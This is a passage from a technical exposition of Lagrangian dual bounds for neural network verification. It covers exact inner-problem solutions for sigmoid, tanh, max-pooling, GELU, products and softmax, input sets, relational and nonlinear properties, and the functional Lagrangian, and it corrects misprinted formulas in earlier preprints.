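When this condition fails, checking the two ends of the range is enough. Testing that the square root exists isn't sufficient, because if $\mu/\lambda$ is negative, $q$ exceeds 1 and the logarithm has no real value.

Take $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ on $[-4, 4]$. Then $q = \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.775$, and the stationary points are ±2.063.

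| $z$ | $\sigma(z)$ | $\varphi(z) = 0.1z - \sigma(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −0.418 |
| −2.063 | 0.113 | −0.319 |
| 2.063 | 0.887 | −0.681 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.582 |

The maximum is about −0.319, at −2.063. The other stationary point is a local minimum. In general, the maximum can only be at the negative stationary point when $\lambda$ is positive, and at the positive one when $\lambda$ is negative, but checking both takes almost no extra time.

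For tanh, the derivative is $1 - \tanh^2 z$, and the stationary points are

$$z_\pm = \pm \operatorname{artanh} \sqrt{1 - \mu/\lambda}, \qquad \text{provided } 0 < \mu/\lambda \le 1.$$

A programmer can test one case against the other, because $\tanh z = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$.

Clipping each stationary point to the range, as Dvijotham and colleagues do, is convenient in a program that handles many neurons at once. It moves any point outside the range to one of the ends, which is already on the list.

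The same method works whenever $h'(z) = \mu/\lambda$ has a formula for its solutions. The table assumes $\lambda \ne 0$. If $\lambda = 0$, $\varphi$ is a straight line, so only the endpoints need checking.

| Function | $h(z)$ | Candidates besides the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| ELU | $z$ for $z \ge 0$, $e^z - 1$ for $z < 0$ | 0, and $\ln(\mu/\lambda)$ if $0 < \mu/\lambda < 1$ |
| Softplus | $\ln(1 + e^z)$ | $\ln\bigl(\mu/(\lambda - \mu)\bigr)$ if $0 < \mu/\lambda < 1$ |
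| Exponential | $e^z$ | $\ln(\mu/\lambda)$ if $\mu/\lambda > 0$ |
| Square | $z^2$ | $\mu/(2\lambda)$ |
| Sine | $\sin z$ | $\pm\arccos(\mu/\lambda) + 2\pi k$ for every whole number $k$, if $\lvert\mu/\lambda\rvert \le 1$ |

A program should discard any candidate outside the range. Sine can have many candidates if the range is wide, but the answer is still exact.

### Errors in the printed sigmoid and tanh formulas

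Copying the formulas from the appendix of the preprint by Dvijotham and colleagues would introduce an error into an implementation. The derivation for the sigmoid correctly includes the logit, but the definitions that follow omit it. They set the candidates for $z$ to $(1 \pm q)/2$, clipped to the range, even though this expression gives values of $\sigma(z)$.

In the example above, the misprinted candidates are 0.113 and 0.887, where $\varphi$ is −0.517 and −0.620. The value at the left end, −0.418, is then the largest on the list, but it is 0.099 below the true maximum.

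An error of this size can produce a false proof even in a network with one neuron. Let the output be $\sigma(x)$ with $x$ between −2 and 2, and take the property that the output is at least 0.2. It is false, since $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.119$. In standard form $c = -1$ and $d = 0.2$, which makes $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the neuron range is $[-4, 4]$, which is valid but too wide, as ranges in deep networks usually are. With $\mu = 0.1$, the input piece is 0.2 and the bound on the violation should be

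$$0.2 + 0.2 - 0.319 = 0.081,$$

which is correct and very close to the true worst violation. The misprinted formula gives $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.418 = -0.018$, and a verifier using it would certify the property.

For tanh, the appendix lists the positive stationary point twice and omits the negative one. When $\lambda$ is positive, the maximum may be at the omitted point. For example, with $\mu = 0.36$ and $\lambda = 1$ on $[-3, 3]$, the stationary points are ±1.099. The true maximum is 0.405, at −1.099, but the largest value among the printed candidates is 0.085, at the right endpoint.

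The correct sigmoid formula, with the logit, appears in a later paper, *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020), which shares some authors with this one. It uses a different dual, in which the inner problem is a minimisation, but the problem has the same form on part of the neuron's range. Changing the sign gives the formula for $z_\pm$ above.

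The errors affect only programs that compute a value smaller than the inner problem's true maximum and use it as the maximum. Theorem 1 is unaffected because it defines the dual function as the true maximum.

### Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer takes a small window of neighbouring values and passes on the largest. Its inner problem involves all the values in the window at once. Each of the $t$ values has its own multiplier $\mu_j$, and the single output has one multiplier $\lambda$:

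$$\max_{\underline z \le z \le \overline z} \; \sum_{j=1}^{t} \mu_j z_j - \lambda \max(z_1, \dots, z_t).$$

The solution takes each value in turn as the winner. Suppose $z_i$ is the largest, and call its value $v$. No other value can exceed $v$. If $\mu_j$ is positive, $z_j$ should be as large as possible, which is the smaller of $\overline z_j$ and $v$. If $\mu_j$ is negative, $z_j$ should be at its lower limit. Only $v$ remains to be chosen, and the function to maximise is

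$$F_i(v) = (\mu_i - \lambda)\,v + \sum_{j \ne i} \Bigl( [\mu_j]_+ \min(\overline z_j, v) + [\mu_j]_-\, \underline z_j \Bigr), \qquad \max_j \underline z_j \le v \le \overline z_i.$$

The range of $v$ starts at the largest lower limit in the window, because the maximum is at least as large as every input's lower limit. If $\overline z_i$ is below the start of this range, $z_i$ can't be the maximum and the program can skip it.

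As $v$ grows, each term $\min(\overline z_j, v)$ rises linearly and then levels off at $\overline z_j$. The slope of $F_i$ can therefore only fall, so $F_i$ is concave and piecewise linear. Its maximum is at an end of the range or at one of the other values' upper limits. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest a binary search for it, but the windows are usually so small that a program can check every candidate. In a window of two by two pixels, any of the four values could be the largest, and each case has at most five candidates, so the program needs at most 20 evaluations.

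For example, let $z_1$ lie in $[0, 2]$ and $z_2$ in $[1, 3]$, with $\mu = (2, 2)$ and $\lambda = 3$. If $z_1$ is larger, $v$ lies in $[1, 2]$ and $F_1(v) = -v + 2v = v$, which is at most 2. If $z_2$ is larger, $v$ lies in $[1, 3]$ and $F_2(v) = -v + 2\min(2, v)$, which rises to 2 at $v = 2$ and then falls to 1 at $v = 3$. The maximum is therefore 2, reached when $z_1 = z_2 = 2$.

The preprint has a sign error here, with $-(\mu_i - \lambda)v$ in place of $(\mu_i - \lambda)v$. In this example the printed formula gives 7, which errs in the safe direction. With $\lambda = 1$ instead of 3, it gives 2, which is unsound because the true maximum is 7. The preprint also lets $v$ start at $\underline z_i$, but the printed function may not be concave below the largest lower limit in the window, so a binary search can stop at the wrong peak.

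This assumes that the windows don't overlap. If they do, a value can belong to several windows, and the inner problem no longer splits into one problem per window. We can fix this by giving each window its own copy of the shared value, which means repeating the corresponding row of the previous layer's weight matrix. Each copy then has its own multiplier and the method works as before, although the bound may be looser because the copies can take different values in the inner problem.

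### Why sampling on a grid is unsound

For an activation function with no convenient formula, Dvijotham and colleagues mention "brute-force discretization of the input domain". The obvious reading is that one evaluates $\varphi$ at many evenly spaced points and keeps the largest value. That value is below the maximum unless the grid contains the maximiser.

The errors of different neurons all have the same sign, so they add up. In the sigmoid example, the best value on a five-point grid that includes −2 is too low by only 0.00016, but a thousand neurons with this error would lower the bound by 0.16.

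The same appendix also gives a safe method, which cuts the range into pieces and bounds $\varphi$ on each piece from above. On a piece $[a, b]$ where $h$ only rises or only falls,

$$\varphi(z) \le \max(\mu a, \mu b) + \max\bigl(-\lambda h(a), -\lambda h(b)\bigr).$$

The formula maximises the two terms separately, so it may evaluate them at opposite ends of the piece. The largest result over all the pieces is an upper bound on $\varphi$ over the whole range. This bound exceeds the true maximum by at most $|\mu|$ times the width of the widest piece, so finer pieces bring it as close as desired.

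For the sigmoid example, where the true maximum is −0.3190, the two methods compare as follows:

| Equal pieces | Largest value at the cut points (unsound) | Bound from the pieces (sound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4180 | 0.3820 |
| 4 | −0.3192 | −0.1192 |
| 16 | −0.3192 | −0.2692 |
| 80 | −0.3191 | −0.3091 |

The best grid value is much closer to the true maximum but can fall below it, so it isn't a valid upper bound. We can correct it if we know a number $K$ that the absolute slope of $\varphi$ never exceeds. Every point of the range is within half a grid step of a grid point, so adding $K$ times half the step to the best grid value gives a valid upper bound. Here the slope stays between −0.15 and 0.1, so $K = 0.15$. With 80 pieces of width 0.1, the correction is 0.0075 and the bound is −0.3116, slightly tighter than the one from the pieces.

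An uncorrected grid can still be useful while a program searches for good multipliers. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extended the Lagrangian method to networks with random weights or inputs. They point out that the inner problems can be solved approximately during the search, as long as the solutions indicate which way to move the multipliers. Only the final evaluation has to be exact or an upper bound. This gives up part of the anytime property, because the program must make one sound evaluation before it can report any bound.

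### GELU and SiLU

Many transformers, the networks behind most language models, use an activation function that is not monotone. The GELU is $h(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. The SiLU is $h(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. Both resemble a smoothed ReLU but dip below zero for negative inputs. The GELU's minimum is about −0.170, at $z \approx -0.752$, and the SiLU's is about −0.278, at $z \approx -1.278$.

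The endpoint formula fails on a piece that contains the dip. For the SiLU on $[-4, 0]$ with $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the function to maximise is $-h$. Its values at the endpoints are 0.072 and 0, so the formula gives 0.072, but the true maximum is 0.278.

A program can fix this by using the function's true minimum on that piece, or any number below it. For pieces that contain the dip, it can replace the smaller of $h(a)$ and $h(b)$ with −0.171 for the GELU and −0.279 for the SiLU. This correction matters only when $\lambda$ is positive. When $\lambda$ is negative, the bound depends on the maximum of $h$, which is always at an end of the piece because both functions fall and then rise.

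The shape of the GELU allows a tighter bound with far fewer pieces. Its second derivative is $(2 - z^2)$ times the normal density, so it is convex between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and concave outside. When $\lambda$ is positive, $\varphi$ has the opposite curvature. It is convex in the two outer regions, so its maximum on each is at an endpoint. In the middle region $\varphi$ is concave and lies below each of its tangents, so any tangent gives an upper bound.

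With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$ on $[-3, 3]$, $\varphi$ is negative at both ends and at $\pm\sqrt2$. In the middle region, the tangent at −0.5 has slope 0.067 and the tangent at 0 has slope −0.3. They cross at a height of 0.072, so $\varphi$ can't exceed 0.072 anywhere in the range. The true maximum is about 0.058, at $z \approx -0.396$, and adding a tangent near the crossing point would tighten the bound. For the SiLU, the curvature changes at about ±2.399 instead of $\pm\sqrt2$. When $\lambda$ is negative, the outer regions need the tangents and the middle region needs only its endpoints.

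Verifiers based on linear bounds offer another route. Suppose that the line $az + b$ lies below $h$ throughout the neuron's range and that $\lambda \ge 0$. Then

$$\varphi(z) \le (\mu - \lambda a)\,z - \lambda b,$$

and the right-hand side is largest at an end of the range. For negative $\lambda$ the same formula works with a line above $h$. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, derived such lines for the GELU, the sine and products of two variables. For the sine they first test the line joining the two ends of the graph. If it crosses the curve, they use a tangent and adjust the point of contact to tighten the bound on the whole network.

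Cutting a neuron's range inside the inner problem brings the computed value closer to the dual function and can't lower it. GenBaB, a program by Shi and colleagues, instead cuts the range to split the entire verification problem in two, with the neuron in the lower part of its range in one half and in the upper part in the other. Each half gets its own bound, which can be tighter than any single bound for the original problem. The middle of the range is often a poor place to cut a curved function, so GenBaB computes in advance which cut leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines and stores the answers in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, splitting raised the share of properties verified from 4% to 60%.

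### Products

Some layers multiply two computed values together. Recurrent networks called LSTMs do this to control what they remember, and transformers do it in their attention layers. For a single product, the inner problem has an exact solution. The task is to maximise

$$\alpha a + \beta b - \lambda ab$$

with $a$ and $b$ each in its own range, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the multipliers for the equations that define $a$ and $b$. When $b$ is fixed the expression is linear in $a$, and when $a$ is fixed it is linear in $b$. The maximum is therefore at one of the four corners of the rectangle of possible values.

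Let $a$ lie in $[-1, 2]$ and $b$ in $[0, 3]$, with all three multipliers equal to 1. The corners $(-1, 0)$, $(-1, 3)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 3)$ give −1, 5, 2 and −1, so the maximum is 5.

The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues can reach the same answer here. The product has two natural lower bounds, $ab \ge -b$ and $ab \ge 3a + 2b - 6$, and each alone gives an upper bound of 8 on the expression. Their average is also a valid lower bound on $ab$, and it gives exactly 5. Earlier work looked for the linear bounds that fit the product most closely on average, and by that measure the two natural bounds are equally good. Shi and colleagues instead optimise the mixing weight for the whole network, because the best fit at one neuron may not give the best final bound.

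Attention layers are harder because they use each value in many products. For every token, roughly a word or part of an image, such a layer computes two vectors, a query and a key, and it multiplies each query by every key. The inner problem for all these products together doesn't split into rectangles, and maximising a general function of this kind over a box is NP-hard. Giving every product its own copies of its two factors lets the corner method work again but loosens the bound. With 64 tokens and 32 numbers in each query, there are 131,072 products.

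### Softmax

The softmax turns a vector of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Classifiers use the softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and attention layers use it to set how much weight each token gets. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so we can leave it out when verifying which label has the highest probability. We need to include it when the property concerns the probability itself, for example that the network's confidence never exceeds a certain limit on an image unlike its training data.

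Berrada and colleagues proved that the maximum of a linear function of the softmax minus a linear function of the scores can be computed exactly over a box, in time proportional to $3^d$ for $d$ scores. Each score can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives $3^d$ combinations. Ten labels give 59,049 combinations, and a cluster of processors solved these problems in milliseconds.

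The inner problem for a softmax inside an attention layer has the same form, with $d$ equal to the number of tokens that share the weight. For 64 tokens, $3^{64}$ is about $3 \times 10^{30}$, so this exact method is out of reach and a verifier needs an upper bound instead. One option is to bound each output separately:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(z)_i \le \frac{e^{\overline z_i}}{e^{\overline z_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\underline z_j}},$$

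with the limits swapped for a lower bound. Maximising the two parts of the inner problem separately then gives a valid bound, but usually a loose one, because it ignores the fact that the outputs add up to 1.

Another option is to break the softmax into an exponential for each score, a sum, the reciprocal of the sum, and a product for each output, and to relax the equations between these steps. The sum is a linear layer, and the exponential is in the table above. The reciprocal $h(s) = 1/s$ has a stationary point at $s = \sqrt{-\lambda/\mu}$ when $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have opposite signs. If each product has its own copy of the reciprocal, it only needs to be checked at its corners. Every inner problem can then be solved exactly for any number of tokens, but the extra relaxed equations can loosen the bound.

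## Which input sets and properties the method can handle

Dvijotham and colleagues place two requirements on a verification problem. The first is that a program can quickly maximise any linear function over the input set, because the input piece of the dual function is a maximisation of this kind. The set must be bounded but need not be convex. The second is that the property is a finite list of linear inequalities on the output:

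$$c_i^\top x^L + d_i \le 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Each inequality gets its own search with its own multipliers, and the property holds if every search reaches a bound of zero or less. The neuron ranges depend only on the network and the input set, so all the searches can share them.

### Formulas for the input piece

Write $v = -(W^0)^\top \mu^0$ for the coefficients of the input, so that the input piece is the maximum of $v^\top x$ minus the constant $(b^0)^\top \mu^0$. For perturbations of a reference input $\hat x$, the maximum has a closed form:

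| Permitted perturbations | Maximum of $v^\top x$ |
|---|---|
| Each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$ | $v^\top \hat x + \varepsilon \sum_i \lvert v_i \rvert$ |
| The Euclidean length of the change is at most $\varepsilon$ | $v^\top \hat x + \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$ |
| The absolute changes add up to at most $\varepsilon$ | $v^\top \hat x + \varepsilon \max_i \lvert v_i \rvert$ |
| At most $k$ inputs change, each by at most $\varepsilon$ | $v^\top \hat x + \varepsilon \times$ (sum of the $k$ largest $\lvert v_i \rvert$) |

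The first three sets are norm balls, and the maximum of $v^\top x$ over each is $v^\top \hat x + \varepsilon \lVert v \rVert_*$. The dual norm $\lVert v \rVert_*$ is the largest value of $v^\top \delta$ over all perturbations $\delta$ with norm at most 1.

For the last set, the best choice is to change the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute coefficients. There are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 784, but sorting the coefficients once finds the best one. If a pixel is too close to black or white to move by $\varepsilon$ in the useful direction, the program replaces $\varepsilon |v_i|$ with the largest gain possible for that pixel.

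The same formulas also give neuron ranges for the first layer. With a neuron's weights in place of $v$, the formula plus the bias gives the upper limit, and subtracting the $\varepsilon$ term instead of adding it gives the lower limit. These ranges matter as much as the input piece does. The earlier network with output $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ shows this, with both multipliers at −0.5, $\hat x = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$:

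| Permitted perturbations | Range of each pre-activation | Neuron pieces | Input piece | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input by at most 1 | $[-2, 2]$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | $[-1.41, 1.41]$ | 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 |
| Absolute changes total at most 1 | $[-1, 1]$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only one input, by at most 1 | $[-1, 1]$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The true maximum is 2 in every row. The input piece doesn't change, so all of the improvement comes from the ranges. Interval arithmetic would start from the lowest and highest value of each input, which are the same in all four rows, so the bound would stay at 3.

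The appendix of the 2018 preprint misprints the formula for norm balls. It subtracts the dual norm instead of adding it and leaves out $\hat x$ and $\varepsilon$. With the minus sign, the formula gives the smallest value over the ball instead of the largest. In the first row of the table, the input piece would become −1 and the upper bound on $y$ would be 1, although the network can output 2.

### Discrete input sets

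Some discrete sets also allow fast maximisation. Suppose the input describes a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes of a graph without loops, using a 1 for each edge in the tree and a 0 for every other edge. A graph with 20 nodes and an edge between every pair has $20^{18}$ spanning trees, about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$, but a program can find the one with the largest total coefficient by going through the edges from the largest coefficient to the smallest and keeping each edge unless it closes a loop with edges already kept.

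Dvijotham and colleagues also list cuts, the sets of edges that run between two groups of nodes, among the inputs the method can handle efficiently. This is true only in special cases, because the coefficients $v$ can have either sign and finding the cut whose coefficients have the largest total is NP-hard for general graphs. A verifier could still get a sound result by using an upper bound on that total.

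Discrete sets have a subtler cost. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, so the input piece is the same for both. Consider a network with one input and the output

$$y = 2\max(x, 0) - 4\max(x - 0.5, 0),$$

which is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and returns to 0 at $x = 1$. If the input can only be 0 or 1, the output is always 0. But interval arithmetic gives the same neuron ranges for the set $\{0, 1\}$ as for the whole interval $[0, 1]$. Every dual bound is therefore valid for $x = 0.5$ as well, and no choice of multipliers can bring it below 1. Verifying $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ separately solves the problem here, but with many binary inputs the number of cases doubles with each one.

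### Robustness to every wrong label

Robustness around an image requires one inequality for each wrong label, in the form given earlier. A max-pooling layer that outputs the highest wrong score would merge these into a single inequality. This requires fewer searches but can't give a better result. The highest wrong score is at least as high as the score of any wrong label, so with the same multipliers the merged bound is at least as large as each separate one.

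Extra layers can also express properties that contain an "or". Suppose a classifier is allowed to answer either "cat" or "dog" for a certain image. Then the score of every other label $j$ must not exceed the larger of the cat and dog scores. Adding a max-pooling layer over those two scores turns this condition into a linear inequality.

### Monotonicity and other comparisons between inputs

A network with one output $f$ is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers the output. For example, a credit score shouldn't fall when an applicant's income rises. Dvijotham and colleagues fix a reference input $\hat x$ and require

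$$f(\hat x) - f(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \ge \hat x.$$

In standard form, $c = -1$ and $d = f(\hat x)$, which takes one run of the network to compute. The set as defined has no upper limit, so the neuron ranges and the input piece can be infinite. Adding a finite upper limit $u$, so that $\hat x \le x \le u$, makes both finite.

A proof with this encoding covers only one reference input, but monotonicity must hold for all of them. The input set also includes $\hat x$, where the violation is exactly zero, so the worst violation is never negative. The proof therefore succeeds only if the bound is exactly zero, which leaves no room for a relaxation gap or a rounding error. In practice, one has to allow a small decrease $\tau$ and prove $f(\hat x) - f(x) \le \tau$.

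We can cover all reference inputs at once by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. The copies receive inputs $a$ and $b$ with $l \le a \le b \le u$, and the property is $f(a) - f(b) \le \tau$. The input piece is still easy to solve, because in each coordinate one of the pairs $(l, l)$, $(l, u)$ or $(u, u)$ is optimal for $(a, b)$. However, the bound is loose because the relaxation treats the hidden neurons of the two copies separately. Even for a single ReLU with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the best dual bound on $f(a) - f(b)$ is 0.5, while the true maximum is 0.

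*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this looseness by adding variables for the differences between matching neurons in the two copies. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges the difference between two inputs, so if $a - b$ is negative, the difference between the outputs lies between $a - b$ and 0. For the single ReLU, this constraint alone lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.

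The program SABRE checks global robustness, which requires any two inputs in a region that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ to produce outputs that differ by at most $\delta$. When the linear-programming bound is too loose, SABRE splits the problem according to the sign of one of the differences. It uses a Lagrangian dual of the linear program to estimate which split will tighten the bound most.

Of 817 problems, an existing verifier that doesn't split solved 115, and SABRE solved another 204. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SABRE solved 67 of the remaining problems when it used the dual's estimates to choose its splits, compared with 44 when it chose them at random. Splitting on differences worked less well on networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. There SABRE solved 23 problems, while two versions that split on individual neurons solved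 28 and 31. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of ReLUs whose sign was undecided in those networks, which weakened each split when $\varepsilon$ was small.

### Counting how often a prediction can switch

Linear properties can also serve as steps in a larger calculation. Dvijotham and colleagues trained classifiers on the history of 10,000 GitHub repositories to predict each day whether a repository will receive more than 40 commits, or saved changes, within 250 days. The inputs include the time left and the progress towards 40. An attacker can alter the input features by up to 3% each day, and the task is to bound how many times the prediction switches between yes and no.

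The number of switches isn't a linear function of the output, so the calculation has two stages. The first stage uses dual bounds to find $R_t$, the set of predictions that the attacker might be able to cause on day $t$. It excludes a prediction only if a bound proves it impossible. The second stage uses dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one day at a time. Let $s_t(a)$ be the largest number of switches up to day $t$ if that day's prediction is $a$. Then

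$$s_t(a) = \max_{b \in R_{t-1}} \bigl( s_{t-1}(b) + [a \ne b] \bigr), \qquad a \in R_t,$$

where $[a \ne b]$ is 1 if the prediction switches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that both predictions are possible on the first two days and only "no" is possible on the next two. The sequence no, yes, no, no has two switches, and no possible sequence has more. If a loose bound fails to exclude "yes" on the third day, the computed maximum rises to three, which is still a valid upper bound. The second stage adds no looseness because the attacker can choose each day's changes independently.

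The paper plots this upper bound next to the number of switches that the best attack achieved, averaged over 100 repositories that the classifiers had not seen. Early predictions were easy to attack because the classifier had little information at that point.

### The sum of two digits

The other compound task in the paper uses pairs of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A classifier reads both digits and a program adds them. The attacker can perturb both images, but the sizes of the two perturbations, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$, must total at most $\varepsilon$. The goal is to bound how far the predicted sum can be from the true one.

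Dvijotham and colleagues leave out their encoding, but the following one is sound. For each wrong label $j$, let $r_a(j)$ be the largest perturbation size at which a dual bound still proves that the first image can't receive that label. Define $r_b(k)$ the same way for the second image, and let both be 0 for the labels that the unperturbed images receive. The attacker can't cause the labels $j$ and $k$ together if $r_a(j) + r_b(k)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The largest error among the remaining pairs of labels is an upper bound on the error in the sum.

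For example, suppose the digits are 3 and 5 and the budget is 6. Suppose also that the bounds exclude every wrong label at this budget except 8 for the first image, with $r_a(8) = 4$, and 9 for the second, with $r_b(9) = 3$. Either mistake is possible alone, but both together would need a budget of more than 7. The error is therefore at most 5, from reading the 3 as an 8. A calculation that gave each image the full budget would allow an error of 9.

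The experiment used a sigmoid network with two hidden layers as the classifier, trained to resist attacks. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the bounds as tight compared with the errors an attack produced. Their graph covers only one randomly chosen pair of images, so it shows that the calculation is feasible but gives little evidence of how tight the bounds usually are.

### Nonlinear properties

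Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, extended verification to properties of the form $F(x, y) \le 0$, where $F$ can be a nonlinear function of the input $x$ and output $y$. They call a property convex-relaxable if a program can efficiently construct a bounded convex set that contains every point $(x, y, z)$ with $z = F(x, y)$. Maximising $z$ over this set, subject to the network's relaxed equations, is a convex problem that gives an upper bound on the violation. They used standard solvers instead of searching over multipliers, but two of their three properties also fit the Lagrangian method after a small change.

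One property concerns the meaning of labels, since mistaking a cat for a dog is usually less serious than mistaking it for a truck. Let $d_j$ be the distance in meaning between label $j$ and the true label. The property limits the expected distance, with the softmax probabilities as weights:

$$\sum_j d_j \, \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}} \le \tau.$$

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it gives the equivalent condition

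$$\sum_j (d_j - \tau)\, e^{y_j} \le 0.$$

This is linear in the exponentials of the scores, so the Lagrangian method can handle it by using the exponential as the activation function of the last layer, with $c_j = d_j - \tau$. Qin and colleagues took their distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and set $\tau = 0.23$. With these distances, any two animals or any two vehicles in CIFAR-10 are at most 0.22 apart, while an animal and a vehicle are at least 0.26 apart.

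Another property comes from physics. A network predicts the next state of a pendulum with friction, and the predicted energy must not exceed the current energy. With mass $m$, length $l$, gravitational acceleration $g$, height $h$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the energy is

$$E = mgh + \tfrac12 m l^2 \omega^2.$$

The property depends on the input as well as the output, and a skip connection can supply the input. The only nonlinear terms are squares, and the inner problem for a square has an exact solution.

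The third property limits the expected error in a sum of digits. Unlike the 2018 task, it gives each image its own perturbation limit and averages over the classifier's probabilities. It contains a product of softmax probabilities for every combination of labels, so it is harder to relax well.

Qin and colleagues measured tightness by comparing the share of test cases they could verify with the share in which an attack found no violation. The share that actually satisfies the property lies between the two. For the pendulum, which has only three state variables, they replaced the attack with a search over a grid of 239,000 points.

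| Property | Size of perturbation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected distance in meaning | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 |
| Expected error in the sum of two digits | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 |
| Expected error in the sum of two digits | 6/255 | about 13 |
| Energy of the pendulum | up to 0.02 | 4.0 |
| Energy of the pendulum | 0.06 | 22.1 |

The figures for the digits are uncertain because the paper's appendix reports larger gaps for two digits, 4.2 points at 2/255 and 19.9 at 6/255. The appendix also shows that the products loosen the bound quickly, with the gap at 2/255 growing to 26.1 points for four digits. The largest image network had 860,000 parameters, and each proof for it took about 3 to 10 seconds.

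The pendulum experiment also showed that test error can miss a serious fault. Qin and colleagues trained one network only to predict the next state and another with an added penalty for violating the energy law. The network trained without the penalty had the lower test error, 0.054 against 0.072, but they could prove the energy property for only 34.5% of test cases, compared with 64.2% for the network trained with it. Over 200 predicted steps, the penalized network's pendulum followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the other network's kept swinging.

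### Multipliers that are functions

The basic method assumes that a network always gives the same output for the same input. In a Bayesian neural network, however, each weight is a random variable, and the prediction is an average over the possible weights. The input can also be random, for example because of sensor noise. Berrada and colleagues handle both cases by replacing each vector of multipliers with a function, in a method they call the functional Lagrangian.

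It is easiest to start without randomness. Write the network as $x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k)$ for $k = 0, \dots, K-1$, and let $\psi(x_K)$ be the violation to bound. For each layer, choose any function $\lambda_{k+1}$ that turns the layer's values into a single number, and add the term

$$\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x_k)) - \lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1})$$

to the objective. Like the ordinary penalties, this term is zero on a true run, whatever the function is, so the maximum of the new objective is still an upper bound. Grouping the terms by layer gives

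$$g(\lambda) = \max_{x_0 \in \mathcal{S}} \lambda_1(F_0(x_0)) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{x_k} \bigl( \lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x_k)) - \lambda_k(x_k) \bigr) + \max_{x_K} \bigl( \psi(x_K) - \lambda_K(x_K) \bigr),$$

where the values of every later layer stay within their neuron ranges.

If every function is linear, $\lambda_k(x) = \theta_k^\top x$, the added term becomes $\theta_{k+1}^\top (F_k(x_k) - x_{k+1})$. This is the ordinary method's penalty, where $\theta_{k+1}$ is the multiplier with its sign reversed. If linear layers and activation layers are counted separately, the functional dual is the same as the dual in the 2018 paper. Berrada and colleagues also proved that quadratic functions, with a semidefinite relaxation of each piece, give the same best bound as the semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang developed for ReLU networks.

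With unrestricted functions, the relaxation gap disappears. Let $\lambda_K = \psi$, and let each earlier function be $\lambda_k(x) = \lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x))$, the violation that results from running the rest of the network from $x$. Every term after the first is then zero, and the first is the original maximisation. The bound is exact but as hard to compute as $p^\star$, so a practical choice has to be between linear functions and these.

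For a random layer, the method replaces $\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x_k))$ with its expected value over the layer's possible outputs. The added terms then average to zero over the random runs of the network. The average of each group of terms can't exceed its maximum, so $g(\lambda)$ is still an upper bound on the expected violation. For the hidden layers, the method only needs to search over single values, even though the true values follow a probability distribution. For the first group, it maximises over the permitted distributions of the input.

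The paper illustrates this with an example that contains an error. The input $X_0$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ with mean 0 and variance 1, which forces it to be either −1 or 1. The next value, $X_1$, follows a normal distribution centred on $X_0^2 = 1$ with variance 1, truncated to $[0, 1]$. The task is to bound the expected value of $e^{-X_1}$. Ignoring the randomness gives a bound of 1, and a linear function $\lambda(x) = \theta x$ gives

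$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \bigl(e^{-x} - \theta x\bigr) + \theta \, \mathbb{E}[X_1].$$

Berrada and colleagues take the mean of $X_1$ to be 1 and get a bound of about 0.37, which is invalid because it is below the true expected value of 0.607. Truncation removes all the values above 1, so the mean is actually 0.540. With the correct mean, the best bound is 0.659, at $\theta = -0.632$, which is valid. The mistake is in the example and doesn't affect the theorem.

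### What remains to be solved at each layer

With linear functions, the hidden layers are no harder than before. If a layer applies an activation function $h$ and then random weights $W$, the piece for neuron $i$ is

$$\max_{\underline z_i \le z \le \overline z_i} \; \bigl(\mathbb{E}[W]^\top \theta_{k+1}\bigr)_i \, h(z) - (\theta_k)_i \, z.$$

This is the one-neuron problem of the ordinary method, with average weights in place of fixed ones, but the neuron ranges must hold for every possible value of the weights. Because a normal distribution is unbounded, Berrada and colleagues cut off the weight distributions at three standard deviations. At the last layer, the property usually concerns the expected softmax, and their exact method for the softmax solves that layer's part of the problem.

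At the input, a linear function uses only the mean of the noise. To use more information about its distribution, Berrada and colleagues add an exponential term:

$$\lambda_1(x) = \alpha^\top x + e^{\gamma^\top x + \kappa}.$$

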